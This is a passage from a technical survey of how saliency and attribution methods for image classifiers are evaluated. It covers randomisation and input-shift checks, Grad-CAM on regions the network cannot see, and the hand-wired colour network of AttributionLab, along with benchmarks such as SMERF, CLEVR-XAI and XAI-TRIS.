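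This reversed part of the original ranking by placing guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on every task, and a random map did not always rank last. Every method's output changed to some degree, so all of them pass if the check is treated as a yes-or-no test. Hedström and colleagues also rated the checks from 0 to 1 by whether their results stay stable under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. The ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. In every setting, at least one revision scored higher than the original, but often by less than 0.05.

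The entropy score's bins record how many attributions have a given size, but not their pixels or channels, so moving every value from the red channel to the green one would leave the entropy unchanged. More broadly, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* that existing evaluations do not compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully, since each has its own implicit assumptions.

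### Shifting the input

Another check keeps the predictions fixed and changes how the image is stored. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that compensates for the shift. If the shift is $m$ and a unit in the first layer has weights $w$ and a constant $b_1$, the new constant is

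$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m.$$

The weights and all predictions stay the same, so Kindermans and colleagues expect the heatmaps to stay the same too. The heatmaps from the gradient and guided backpropagation did, but those from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline changed.

A colour offset can change an explanation without changing the classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier sums red minus green over 100 pixels, and the software adds 0.2 to every red value. Subtracting 20 from the score restores every prediction. Under gradient times input, however, the attribution of a pure red pixel rises from 1 to 1.2, and that of a black background pixel rises from 0 to 0.2. This matters in practice because software often subtracts an average value from each channel before passing an image to the network.

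Integrated gradients was unaffected by the uniform shift when Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest value in the shifted data as the baseline. With colour, the user has to find the minimum for each channel separately. In the example, the lowest value over all three channels is still 0, and using it as the baseline would leave the extra 0.2 in the red attributions. Kindermans and colleagues also tested a shift that varies across the image, adding a faint drawing of a cat to every digit and compensating for it in the network. The cat appeared in the maps of several methods, including integrated gradients with either baseline.

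A defender of integrated gradients can object that the shift changes the comparison, because a baseline of zero is black in the original digits and white in the shifted ones. This objection defends the formula, but it doesn't justify leaving the baseline at zero without checking which colour it represents.

The check shows whether a map is stable when the colour coding changes. Guided backpropagation passes it, but a map can be stable without containing any information about colour. The check also differs from tinting a photograph and giving it to an unchanged network, which may well change the prediction.

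### Regions the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether heatmaps mark parts of an image that cannot affect the prediction. They modified VGG16, a convolutional network, by permanently setting to zero all connections from the lower part of its last feature maps to later layers. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, about 24% of its area, could not influence the output. The network still included the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% without this change.

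Taimeskhanov and colleagues then stacked two objects of the same class in each test image, one of them in the unseen region. They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values in the unseen region and dividing that by the same quantity for the whole image. On their scale of 0 to 100, a perfect map scores 0. A completely even map would score about 49, because the unseen region covers 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on stacked ImageNet photographs, and most related methods scored between 20 and 33. EigenCAM scored 51.7, slightly worse than an even map, and only HiResCAM scored 0.

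Grad-CAM can highlight regions the network ignores because it applies a single weight to each feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with an activation of 1. The gradient of the class score is 2 at the upper cell and 0 at the lower one, which the network ignores. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and assigns 1 to both cells. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so it assigns 2 to the upper cell and 0 to the lower one.

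Passing both randomisation checks doesn't guarantee that a map highlights the right regions, because Grad-CAM passed them and can still highlight regions that have no effect on the prediction. This error could also mislead a test for colour dependence. If a feature map responds to red, Grad-CAM may highlight every red object in a scene, including those that don't affect the prediction. A user might take this as strong evidence that the classifier relies on red across the whole image.

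### Responding to the weights without revealing colour

A method strictly fails the weight randomisation check if its map is the same for all possible weights. Such a method can't detect colour dependence, because it gives the same map for a colour classifier and a shape classifier. A high similarity score between maps is weaker evidence against a method, because summing the three colour channels before comparing the maps can erase a difference that exists only between the channels.

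Passing the check proves much less, because a method can pass and still not show whether a classifier uses colour or shape. Gradient times input gave the colour and shape classifiers worked out by hand earlier the same heatmap after scaling, with even brightness over the object. Random weights would break up that even patch into unrelated positive and negative values, so the method would respond clearly to randomisation.

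Randomisation removes at once everything the network has learned. The saliency map may change because the network no longer finds the object, no longer uses its colour or no longer uses its outline. Training on shuffled labels has the same drawback, because the labels correspond to no property of the images. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks are more specific, but in each one the decisive pixels lie in a different place from the rest of the visible content. If one network sorts coloured digits by colour and another sorts them by shape, both need the pixels of the digit. Their maps could then coincide, for the reason Yona and Greenfeld give for ordinary digits.

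A more relevant comparison would use networks trained on identical images, some with colour labels and some with shape labels. Two colour networks trained from different random starting weights will also produce somewhat different maps, so the experimenter needs to measure that difference too. If maps correlate at 0.6 both between two colour networks and between a colour network and a shape network, this measure detects no effect of the cue. If the second correlation is only 0.2, the cue does affect the maps. Even then, a user with one classifier and one heatmap may not be able to tell from the map that the decision depended on colour.

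## Testing methods on a network wired by hand to recognise colours

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues presented AttributionLab, a test environment that includes networks they wired by hand, and they revised it in 2024. Their main network receives an image with patches in several colours and outputs the colour with the most pixels. Because the network is built to decide by colour, the results apply directly to colour and do not have to be extrapolated from tests with tags or stripes.

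Each image has four patches on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). The patches are triangles, squares or circles of random size, and each has its own colour. Their shapes do not affect the label. Each pixel inside a patch has an equal chance of getting the patch's colour or the background colour, so about half of every patch is background.

### A detector for one exact colour

The first stage of the network compares every pixel with a list of fixed colours. It consists of ordinary rectifiers (ReLUs). The smallest building block tests whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

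$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

If $x$ is greater than $i$, the two inner terms differ by exactly 1. Otherwise both are zero. Subtracting one such test from another gives a function that equals 1 only when $x$ is $N$:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

The detector for a target colour $(R, G, B)$ applies this function to each channel, adds the three results and subtracts 2:

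$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

The output is 1 if all three channels match and 0 otherwise. The table shows this calculation for an orange target, (255, 127, 0), and three pixels.

| Pixel | $I_{255}(r)$ | $I_{127}(g)$ | $I_0(b)$ | Sum minus 2 | Detector output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (255, 127, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (255, 128, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
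| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first two pixels would look identical to a person, but the detector accepts only the first.

### Counting pixels and reacting to unknown colours

Each target colour has its own detector, which outputs a grid of ones and zeros. Convolutional layers then add up the values in each grid. In the simplest version, all filter weights are 1 and each filter moves by its own width, so it counts no pixel twice. For example, a 3 × 3 filter followed by a 2 × 2 filter reduces a 6 × 6 grid to its total.

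Training rarely produces such regular weights, so the default version of the network uses pairs of layers with irregular ones. If filter $i$ has the weight $w_{ij}$ at position $j$, and the second layer multiplies that filter's output by $m_i$, the count is still correct as long as

$$\sum_i m_i w_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

For example, two filters might have weights of 0.4 and 1.6 at some position, and the second layer might halve both outputs. A pixel there would then count as 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The totals become the class scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

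A trained network can behave unpredictably when it receives an image unlike its training data. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues add redundant channels that respond to any colour the network does not know:

$$R(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_i C_i(r,g,b)\Big),$$

where the sum covers the target colours and the background. $R$ is 0 for a known colour and 1 for any other. Random weights connect these channels to the counting stage, so an unknown colour shifts the class scores arbitrarily. Black is an unknown colour for this network, although it looks almost the same as the background.

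### The signed ground truth

Since the network's rule is known, every pixel has a known role. Pixels of the winning colour have a true value of +1 because they add to its score. Pixels of the other target colours have a value of −1 because they add to their own colour's score, which lowers the winning colour's probability. Background pixels have a value of 0.

Giving all rival pixels the same −1 is a simplification. A small change in a rival's score affects the winner's probability in proportion to the rival's own probability. If the four colours have 12, 10, 5 and 3 pixels, a slight change in the second colour's score therefore has $e^{7} \approx 1{,}100$ times the effect of the same change in the fourth colour's. A method that faithfully explained the probability would give the fourth colour almost no weight, and this would be marked wrong against the ground truth. The winner's raw score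 has no negative pixels, since it depends only on the winner's own count.

### Soft precision and recall

To compare a heatmap with this truth, Zhang and colleagues adapt two standard measures to continuous values. If $a_j$ is the attribution of pixel $j$ and $g_j$ its true value, then

$$\mathrm{Pr} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \mathrm{Re} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Pr}\,\mathrm{Re}}{\mathrm{Pr} + \mathrm{Re}}.$$

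Precision (Pr) is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall (Re) measures how much of the relevant area the map covers, and $F_1$ combines the two. Positive attributions are first divided by the largest positive value, and negative ones by the size of the most negative value, so that all attributions lie between −1 and 1. One score compares positive attributions with the +1 pixels, a second compares negative attributions with the −1 pixels, and a third, "overall" score ignores all signs.

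Take an image of six pixels:

| Pixel | True value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Winning colour | +1 | 1 |
| Winning colour | +1 | 0.5 |
| Winning colour | +1 | 0 |
| Other target colour | −1 | −1 |
| Other target colour | −1 | 0.5 |
| Background | 0 | 0.5 |

The positive attributions add up to 2.5, of which 1.5 is on the winning colour. Precision is therefore 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5 and the positive $F_1$ is 0.55, just above the pass mark of 0.5. The overall $F_1$ is higher, at 0.71, because the fifth pixel counts as correct despite its wrong sign. If every attribution had the opposite sign, the overall $F_1$ would still be 0.71, but the positive $F_1$ would be zero.

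The pass mark is easier to reach in some images than in others. A useless map with the same value at every pixel has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of relevant pixels. Its $F_1$ is 0.18 if those pixels cover 10% of the image, but 0.5 if they cover a third. The scaling can also penalise a good map. If a map marks only the 100 relevant pixels, one with a value of 1 and the rest with 0.1, its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.11 and its $F_1$ is 0.20.

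### Results with different baselines

Integrated gradients pass with the true background as the baseline and fail with a black one. The two baselines differ by only 20 units per channel, and most users would consider either one dark and neutral.

The failure follows from completeness. Going from black to the background colour switches off the redundant channels, which changes the scores. Integrated gradients must assign that change to the background pixels, where it appears as random positive and negative values. With the true baseline, every background pixel equals its baseline value and receives zero attribution.

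The map from the black baseline has some basis, because this network does react to black. The ground truth leaves out that reaction because it treats the grey background as the absence of evidence. The two maps therefore measure different things, as with the red and greyscale baselines discussed earlier. In practice, users of a trained network seldom know which colour it treats as neutral, and Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating a baseline for each image, perhaps with a generative model.

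Occlusion slides a small window over the image, painting over the pixels beneath it, and records how the score changes. It shows the same pattern, passing only when the window has the background colour. Even then its precision is imperfect, because a 5 × 5 pixel window covers relevant and irrelevant pixels together.

### Results that depend on patches, signs and blur

LIME gives all pixels in a superpixel the same attribution, so its result depends on how the software divides the image. Zhang and colleagues found a noticeable difference between two common segmentation programs, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb. Because the patches are speckled, a superpixel that exactly fits the winning patch is about half background, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an $F_1$ of 0.67. If the superpixel is twice as large as the patch, precision drops to 0.25 and $F_1$ to 0.4, which counts as a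 fail. Superpixels from the Segment Anything Model, a large pretrained segmentation network, substantially improved LIME's scores.

DeepSHAP compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline and passes the differences back to the pixels. It found the relevant pixels well when the score ignored signs, but its positive and negative scores were both low. It sometimes gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs, although the network counts them in the same way. This is a serious error for a question about colour, because the map can present the winning colour as evidence against the prediction.

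The wrong signs may not be entirely due to DeepSHAP itself. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a black baseline and measured its output after the softmax. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) later found in *XAI-Units* that Captum, a widely used software library, applies a normalisation step of DeepLIFT, the method behind DeepSHAP, to the wrong output. Correcting the step reduced the average error on one task from 62.9 to zero. Anyone repeating the colour test should rule out the baseline and the software as causes before attributing the wrong signs to the method.

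Grad-CAM and information bottleneck attribution (IBA) pass the test only for positive evidence. IBA, which restricts the information flowing through a layer to find which parts the prediction needs, cannot produce negative values. Grad-CAM usually starts from the winning colour's raw score, which the rival colours do not affect. Guided backpropagation also had high recall for the winning colour but missed the negative pixels. These omissions are limits of what the methods are designed to explain rather than errors about the network.

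Grad-CAM and IBA also enlarge a coarse map to the size of the image, which blurs it and lowers its precision. Among eight methods ranked by positive $F_1$, IBA came second and Grad-CAM last, so Grad-CAM's pass does not mean that it marked the pixels accurately.

Extremal perturbation, which searches for a small region that preserves the output, had higher recall than precision. The user must set the size of the region in advance, and Zhang and colleagues chose 10% of the image. If the winning colour covered only 2%, even the best region would have a precision of 0.2 and an $F_1$ of 0.33.

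They also showed maps for a trained VGG16 network on photographs and saw similar mixed signs, blur and dependence on superpixels. This makes it more plausible that the results apply to ordinary networks, but nobody knows which pixels VGG16 used in those photographs.

### Unknown colours in insertion and deletion scores

Researchers who lack a ground truth often score a heatmap by altering the image. The deletion test replaces pixels with a fill colour, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plots the probability of the class. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Sensitivity-N repeatedly replaces a new random set of $N$ pixels and correlates the change in probability with the sum of those pixels'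 attributions.

All three tests assume that a change in the output shows how important the replaced pixels were. Suppose orange leads green by 5 pixels to 3, and a black pixel happens to add 0.5 to green's score and nothing to orange's. Painting ten background pixels black raises green's score to 8 and flips the prediction, although every coloured pixel is still there. A map that ranked those background pixels first would do well in the deletion test. The insertion test starts from a black canvas, which contains 50,176 unknown pixels for the 224 × 224 images of Zhang and colleagues.

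They ranked eight methods with each test and compared each ranking with the ranking by $F_1$. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between the two. The last two columns are recalculated from the paper's ranks for each method.

| Test | Reported, no reaction to unknown colours | Reported, with reaction | From listed ranks, no reaction | From listed ranks, with reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
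| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.36 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

According to the reported figures, the insertion test loses nearly all its agreement with the truth when the network reacts to unknown colours, and the deletion test loses some. Figures calculated from the listed ranks differ from those reported, but they change in the same direction.

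A more serious flaw in the comparison is that Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by positive $F_1$ for the network with the reaction but by overall $F_1$ for the other network. Deletion put the eight methods in the same order for both networks, so its correlation appears to decline only because the $F_1$ ranking changed. The insertion order changed mainly because DeepSHAP went from first place to last. Among the other seven methods, only the bottom two swapped places. If the overall $F_1$ ranking is used for both networks, the insertion correlation falls from 0.76 to 0.50. An appendix also describes the supposedly unaffected network as still susceptible to unknown colours.

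A simpler version of the environment has only black and white pixels, and its network outputs the number of white pixels modulo 30. Because black is the true background, replacing pixels with black doesn't create unfamiliar inputs. Correlations with the ground truth were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N. But Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the tests to the modulo output by changing one pixel at a time and counting the steps at which the output changed. This count equals the number of white pixels replaced, which is the ground truth, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

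The hand-wired network therefore shows that unknown colours can distort these scores, but not how large the distortion usually is. Work on trained networks supports the general concern. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six methods changed with the fill colour. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes filling the gaps with generated content that the classifier can recognise as a valid alternative. The tests are still commonly used. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and repeats the evaluation with two kinds of replacement because the result depends on which kind is used.

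The choice of fill matters even more with colour-dependent classifiers, because black or grey can be the colour of a class. Removing pixels would then add evidence for that class.

### Hand-wired and trained networks

Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that fails in a simple, controlled setting can also be unreliable in a complex one. This is a reasonable warning, but a hand-wired network can also be harder to explain than a trained one. For example, at channel values between whole numbers, the colour detector's response to each channel rises from 0 to 1 within a single unit and falls just as steeply. Along the straight line from black to the orange target, the output stays at 0 until the last 1/382 of the distance. Ignoring the redundant channels, integrated gradients approximated at the midpoints of 20 equal steps misses this stretch and gives the pixel an attribution of 0. With 300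 steps, one midpoint falls inside the stretch and the attribution is 1.27 instead of 1. A trained network would probably respond to a range of similar oranges, which is easier for such an approximation to detect.

Lee and colleagues extended hand-wiring to networks that process tables of numbers. They built a network for each of several simple behaviours, such as one input cancelling another, and trained other networks on the same tasks. Most methods had smaller errors on the hand-wired networks, as expected if training only approximates the intended rule. The cancellation task was an exception. The mean squared error of integrated gradients was 0.175 on the hand-wired network and 0.060 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that their wiring pushes internal gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over several units. They accept that methods may perform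 differently in practice than on hand-wired networks.

None of the hand-wired image networks in AttributionLab is a transformer, a design that splits an image into patches and lets each patch use information from the others. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks and found that method rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. Lee and colleagues tested both designs on coloured shapes against textured backgrounds, but they trained their networks instead of wiring them by hand. When backgrounds and shapes were unrelated, 94% to 96% of the attribution fell on the shape for the convolutional network and 68% to 71% for the transformer. Without a hand-wired transformer for comparison, it is unclear whether the methods work less well on transformers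 or this transformer really used more of the background.

Other recent tests choose a different compromise. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses randomly coloured shapes on busy backgrounds and assumes that a trained network relies on the shapes, which brings back the uncertainty that hand-set weights remove. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with a formula. If $G$ is the true object and $S$ the set of visible pixels, the score is the share of the object that is visible:

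$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

The formula provides an exact ground truth, but it has no layers, so it cannot be used to test Grad-CAM and related methods. The colour network of Zhang and colleagues has both layers and gradients, so it can be used to test a wider range of methods.

A third option is to use a trained network and measure how much each part of an image affects its output, which gives the ground truth. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build on an earlier set of artificial birds assembled from separate parts. The experimenter renders the bird again without part $S_j$ and records the change in the output, $g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$. This ground truth includes the effect of any misleading cue the network has learned. They extended the method to black-and-white images, tables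 and time series, and found significant limitations in nine common explanation methods. To test for colour, the experimenter could render the part in another colour instead of removing it.

### The right pixels for two different rules

The network in AttributionLab decides by colour, but the scores measure only whether a map marks the correct pixels. If the four target colours have different red values, none equal to the background's 20, a second network that uses only $I_R(r)$ would count the same pixels and give the same answer for every image in the set. It would ignore green and blue, whereas the original network requires an exact mixture of all three colours. A map that marks exactly the winning pixels would get an $F_1$ of 1 for both networks.

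Scoring the three channels separately could distinguish these networks, but it would need a ground truth for each channel. The full detector treats its channels alike, since a mismatch in any one sets the output to zero. But with the true background as the baseline, integrated gradients give an orange pixel about 0.65 for red, 0.30 for green and 0.06 for blue, in proportion to the channels' distances from the background (235, 107 and 20). The Shapley rule would give each channel one third. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give blue nothing, although a pixel with any other blue value would not count as orange.

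## Scoring heatmaps of trained classifiers against a known cue

A hand-wired network has an exact ground truth, but the classifiers that people want to explain learn their rules from data. Experimenters can train a classifier on images arranged so that only one cue leads to high accuracy, then measure how much of a heatmap falls on the pixels that carry this cue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues did this with photographs of birds in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), and one of their five cues was a shift in hue.

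### Altered bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs per bird species and trained 34-layer ResNets from random weights to tell two species apart. They first weakened the link between the bird and its label by keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. The expected accuracy of a network that uses only the bird is then at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, this is 50%, the same as guessing.

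Next, they altered the photographs with a positive label and left the rest unchanged. Each network learned from photographs with one of these alterations:

- blurring outside a central circle
- dimming inside a central circle, strongest in the middle
- a hue shift inside a vertical stripe, which raises the hue and then lowers it from top to bottom
- noise inside a vertical stripe, where some pixels take random colours
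- a watermark of "IMG" and four random digits, at a random position within a fixed rectangle

With random labels, a network that reaches 95% accuracy must be using the alteration, because the probability of getting at least 190 of the 200 test photographs for a pair of species right by luck is below $10^{-43}$. Without random labels, a cue that matches the labels does not guarantee that the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the labels perfectly and treated the background as the ground truth. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could also classify them from the foreground alone.

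The ground truth is the region $F$ that the alteration could affect. It is the same in altered and unaltered photographs, because a network can also decide by the absence of the alteration. If $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and the image has $D$ pixels, the attribution percentage is

$$A(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}.$$

A heatmap's score should be close to 100% if the network uses only the alteration. A map of random values scores about the same as the altered region's share of the image.

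### Hue and brightness compared with a watermark

In the main experiment, 70% of 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues scored gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps for these networks, and no method was consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40% there, so SHAP got about half of the way from a random map to a perfect one:

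$$\frac{0.69 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 0.48.$$

This average hides large differences between the alterations. With the watermark, SHAP's percentage rose as the network became more accurate during training, as it should. With the hue shift, the dimming, the blur and the noise, any rise was slight or erratic. SHAP's percentage was also higher for larger watermarks, while no method responded consistently to stronger shifts in hue or brightness. Finding larger watermarks more easily is of limited use, because users most need help with artefacts they can barely see.

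In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the birds informative again by raising $r$ from 0.5 towards 1. They applied the Shapley rule to accuracy to calculate how much credit the altered region should get. For a nearly perfect network, the region's share is at least $1.5 - r$, because the bird alone can raise accuracy from 0.5 to at most $r$. At $r = 0.8$, the region should get at least 70%. Although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, its percentage fell clearly with increasing $r$ only for the watermark, and not for hue, brightness or the other alterations.

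These experiments provide direct but discouraging evidence on colour. They test whether a heatmap finds the stripe, not whether it shows that hue decided the classification. The noise cue also fills a vertical stripe, so a perfect heatmap could look the same for both cues. The hue shift can also change brightness. Moving pure red a tenth of the way round the hue circle gives the orange (1, 0.6, 0) and raises the luminance from 0.30 to 0.65, so a network could find the stripe partly by brightness.

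The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to detect the watermark and gave the negative label by default. LIME can hide an existing watermark but cannot add a missing one. The same difficulty would arise if a classifier labelled a photograph "normal" because it contained no unusual colour. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining a real classifier, developers train others that are certain to use a known cue and check that their chosen method highlights it.

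### Rules that involve several objects

In the bird photographs, one region decides the label. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces SMERF, a benchmark that tests heatmaps when the rule involves several objects. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of these objects may be missing.

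SMERF has seven rules. Two are simple. In one, the label depends only on whether the large box is present, and in the other, only on which letter appears. A third rule requires both boxes for a positive label. The other four are conditional. In one of these, the small box determines the label when the large box is present, and the letter determines it when the large box is absent. To confirm that the networks had learned these rules, Kim and colleagues measured their accuracy separately on each combination of objects. The lowest accuracy was 90%.

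They scored each heatmap by the shares of its attribution that fell on the objects that mattered and on those that did not. A method succeeded on a combination if more than half of the attribution fell on the objects that mattered. They preferred these shares to the more common intersection over union (IOU), which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and measures their overlap with the mask. In their example, a map puts 75% of its attribution on the relevant object and 24% on another. The IOU is 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the other, so it does not reflect the second highlight.

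For the simple rules, most methods put more than half of their attribution on the relevant object on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and guided backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to an image drew attribution away from the relevant one, although the rule stayed the same. When images contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination for both simple rules.

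All methods did worse on the complex rules. Only one, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), succeeded on every combination for any of these rules, and only for the rule that requires both boxes. The heatmaps from integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a viewer could not tell the rules apart. Results were worse still when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, with every method scoring far below one half on its worst combination, even for the simple rules.

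Some of these failures may reflect the choice of ground truth. Under the conditional rule described above, the correct answer for an image with the large box and the letter B is 0, because the large box is present and the small one is missing. The ground truth is therefore the large box alone. Thirteen of fifteen methods had their worst score on this combination, and most of them gave more attribution to the letter. But the network might output 0 for an entirely black image, which it never saw in training. In that case, adding the letter first raises the output to 1, and adding the box then lowers it to 0. If the box is added first, neither object changes the output. Averaging over the two orders gives exact Shapley values of +½ for the letter and −½ for the box. Each object then receives half of the absolute attribution, which would be a failure under SMERF's scoring.

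SMERF does not test the use of colour, because all its objects are white. Its results are still a reason for caution in colour tests, since a classifier could use colour only in some cases, such as when an object's outline is unclear.

### Questions about coloured objects

CLEVR-XAI, the set of rendered scenes by Arras and colleagues, includes questions about colour, unlike SMERF. It has 10,000 scenes of three to ten objects on a grey surface, in eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials. 39,761 questions are about the colour, shape, size or material of a single object, and the mask covers that object. Another 100,000 questions also involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations. Several objects may matter for these questions, so Arras and colleagues made masks ranging from only the objects the question singles out to every object in the scene.

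They used two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside the mask. Rank accuracy takes the $K$ pixels with the highest values, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask $M$, and calculates the share of them that lie inside it:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p}{\sum_p R_p}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_{\text{top }K} \cap M|}{K}.$$

Here $R_p$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $p$ after combining the three channels. A few very high values outside the object can greatly lower a map's mass accuracy but barely affect its rank accuracy.

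The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly. The table gives average scores for its correct answers. Excitation backpropagation is similar to LRP, and VarGrad uses the variance of the gradients across noisy copies of the image instead of their mean.

| Method | Mass, all single-object questions | Mass, colour questions | Rank, all single-object questions | Rank, colour questions |
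|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
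| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

These scores are optimistic because Arras and colleagues gave each method the settings that worked best on the masks. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy with the settings its inventors recommend.

Mass accuracy also depends on the object's size. For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, it rose from 0.49 to 0.82 for the gradient and from 0.09 to 0.29 for Grad-CAM. The methods ranked much the same on the complex questions, where LRP scored 0.82 and integrated gradients 0.67 with the strictest mask. Integrated gradients scored 0.97 when the mask covered every object, so most of the attribution that missed the right object fell on other objects rather than the background.

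Most scores change little when only the colour questions are counted. The largest change in mass accuracy is 0.06, for guided backpropagation and Deconvnet. If colour questions make up about a quarter of the single-object questions, guided backpropagation averaged about 0.56 on the other three kinds (shape, size and material), compared with 0.64 on colour. The 0.56 combines all three kinds, so it can't be used to compare colour questions with shape questions alone.

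Attribution outside the object is easier to call an error when the question is about colour, because the answer can lie only on the object itself. By contrast, a network could recognise a shape partly from the object's shadow, which the masks leave out.

The questions also do not isolate colour as a cue. The network has to find the small metal sphere by its size, material and shape before it can say what colour the sphere is, and it has to use colour to find the large red object before it can name the object's shape. A heatmap that marks the right object could therefore reflect the property that identified the object, the property the question asks for, or both.

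The ranking reverses that of the randomisation checks, which guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that those checks are too far removed from the prediction. More than half of guided backpropagation's attribution fell on the one object the question was about, whereas maps that merely copied the image would spread over all the objects in the scene. The maps must therefore depend on the question as well as the image. Grad-CAM's low score is compatible with passing the randomisation checks, because a map can respond to the network's weights and still be too coarse to pick out a small object.

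### Random maps, edge filters and suppressors

A mask score needs to be compared with the scores of maps that use no information from the network. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) compared sixteen explanation methods with random values, two edge-detection filters and the test image. Their images are grey and contain T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks, on backgrounds of independent noise for each pixel, smoothed noise or greyscale photographs. They trained linear classifiers, ordinary multi-layer networks and convolutional networks, and adjusted the strength of the figures until accuracy was at least 80%.

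Besides mass accuracy, Clark and colleagues used a score based on the cost of moving the heatmap's values to the correct pixels. If $\mathrm{OT}$ is the average distance that the values have to travel and $\delta_{\max}$ is the longest distance in the image, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{OT}}{\delta_{\max}}.$$

This score penalises near misses only lightly. The longest distance in a 64 by 64 image is about 89 pixels, so a map with the right shape but nine pixels off target still scores about 0.90.

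Results varied so much that Clark and colleagues could not name a best method. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or edge filters. When the figures could appear anywhere, in any of four orientations, on smoothed noise, one edge filter beat nearly all the explanation methods. Clark and colleagues advise caution about this result, because the figures had to be very conspicuous for the networks to learn the task. Conspicuous figures also make the task easy for an edge filter. Still, a high mask score on such images does not show that a heatmap contains information about the network.

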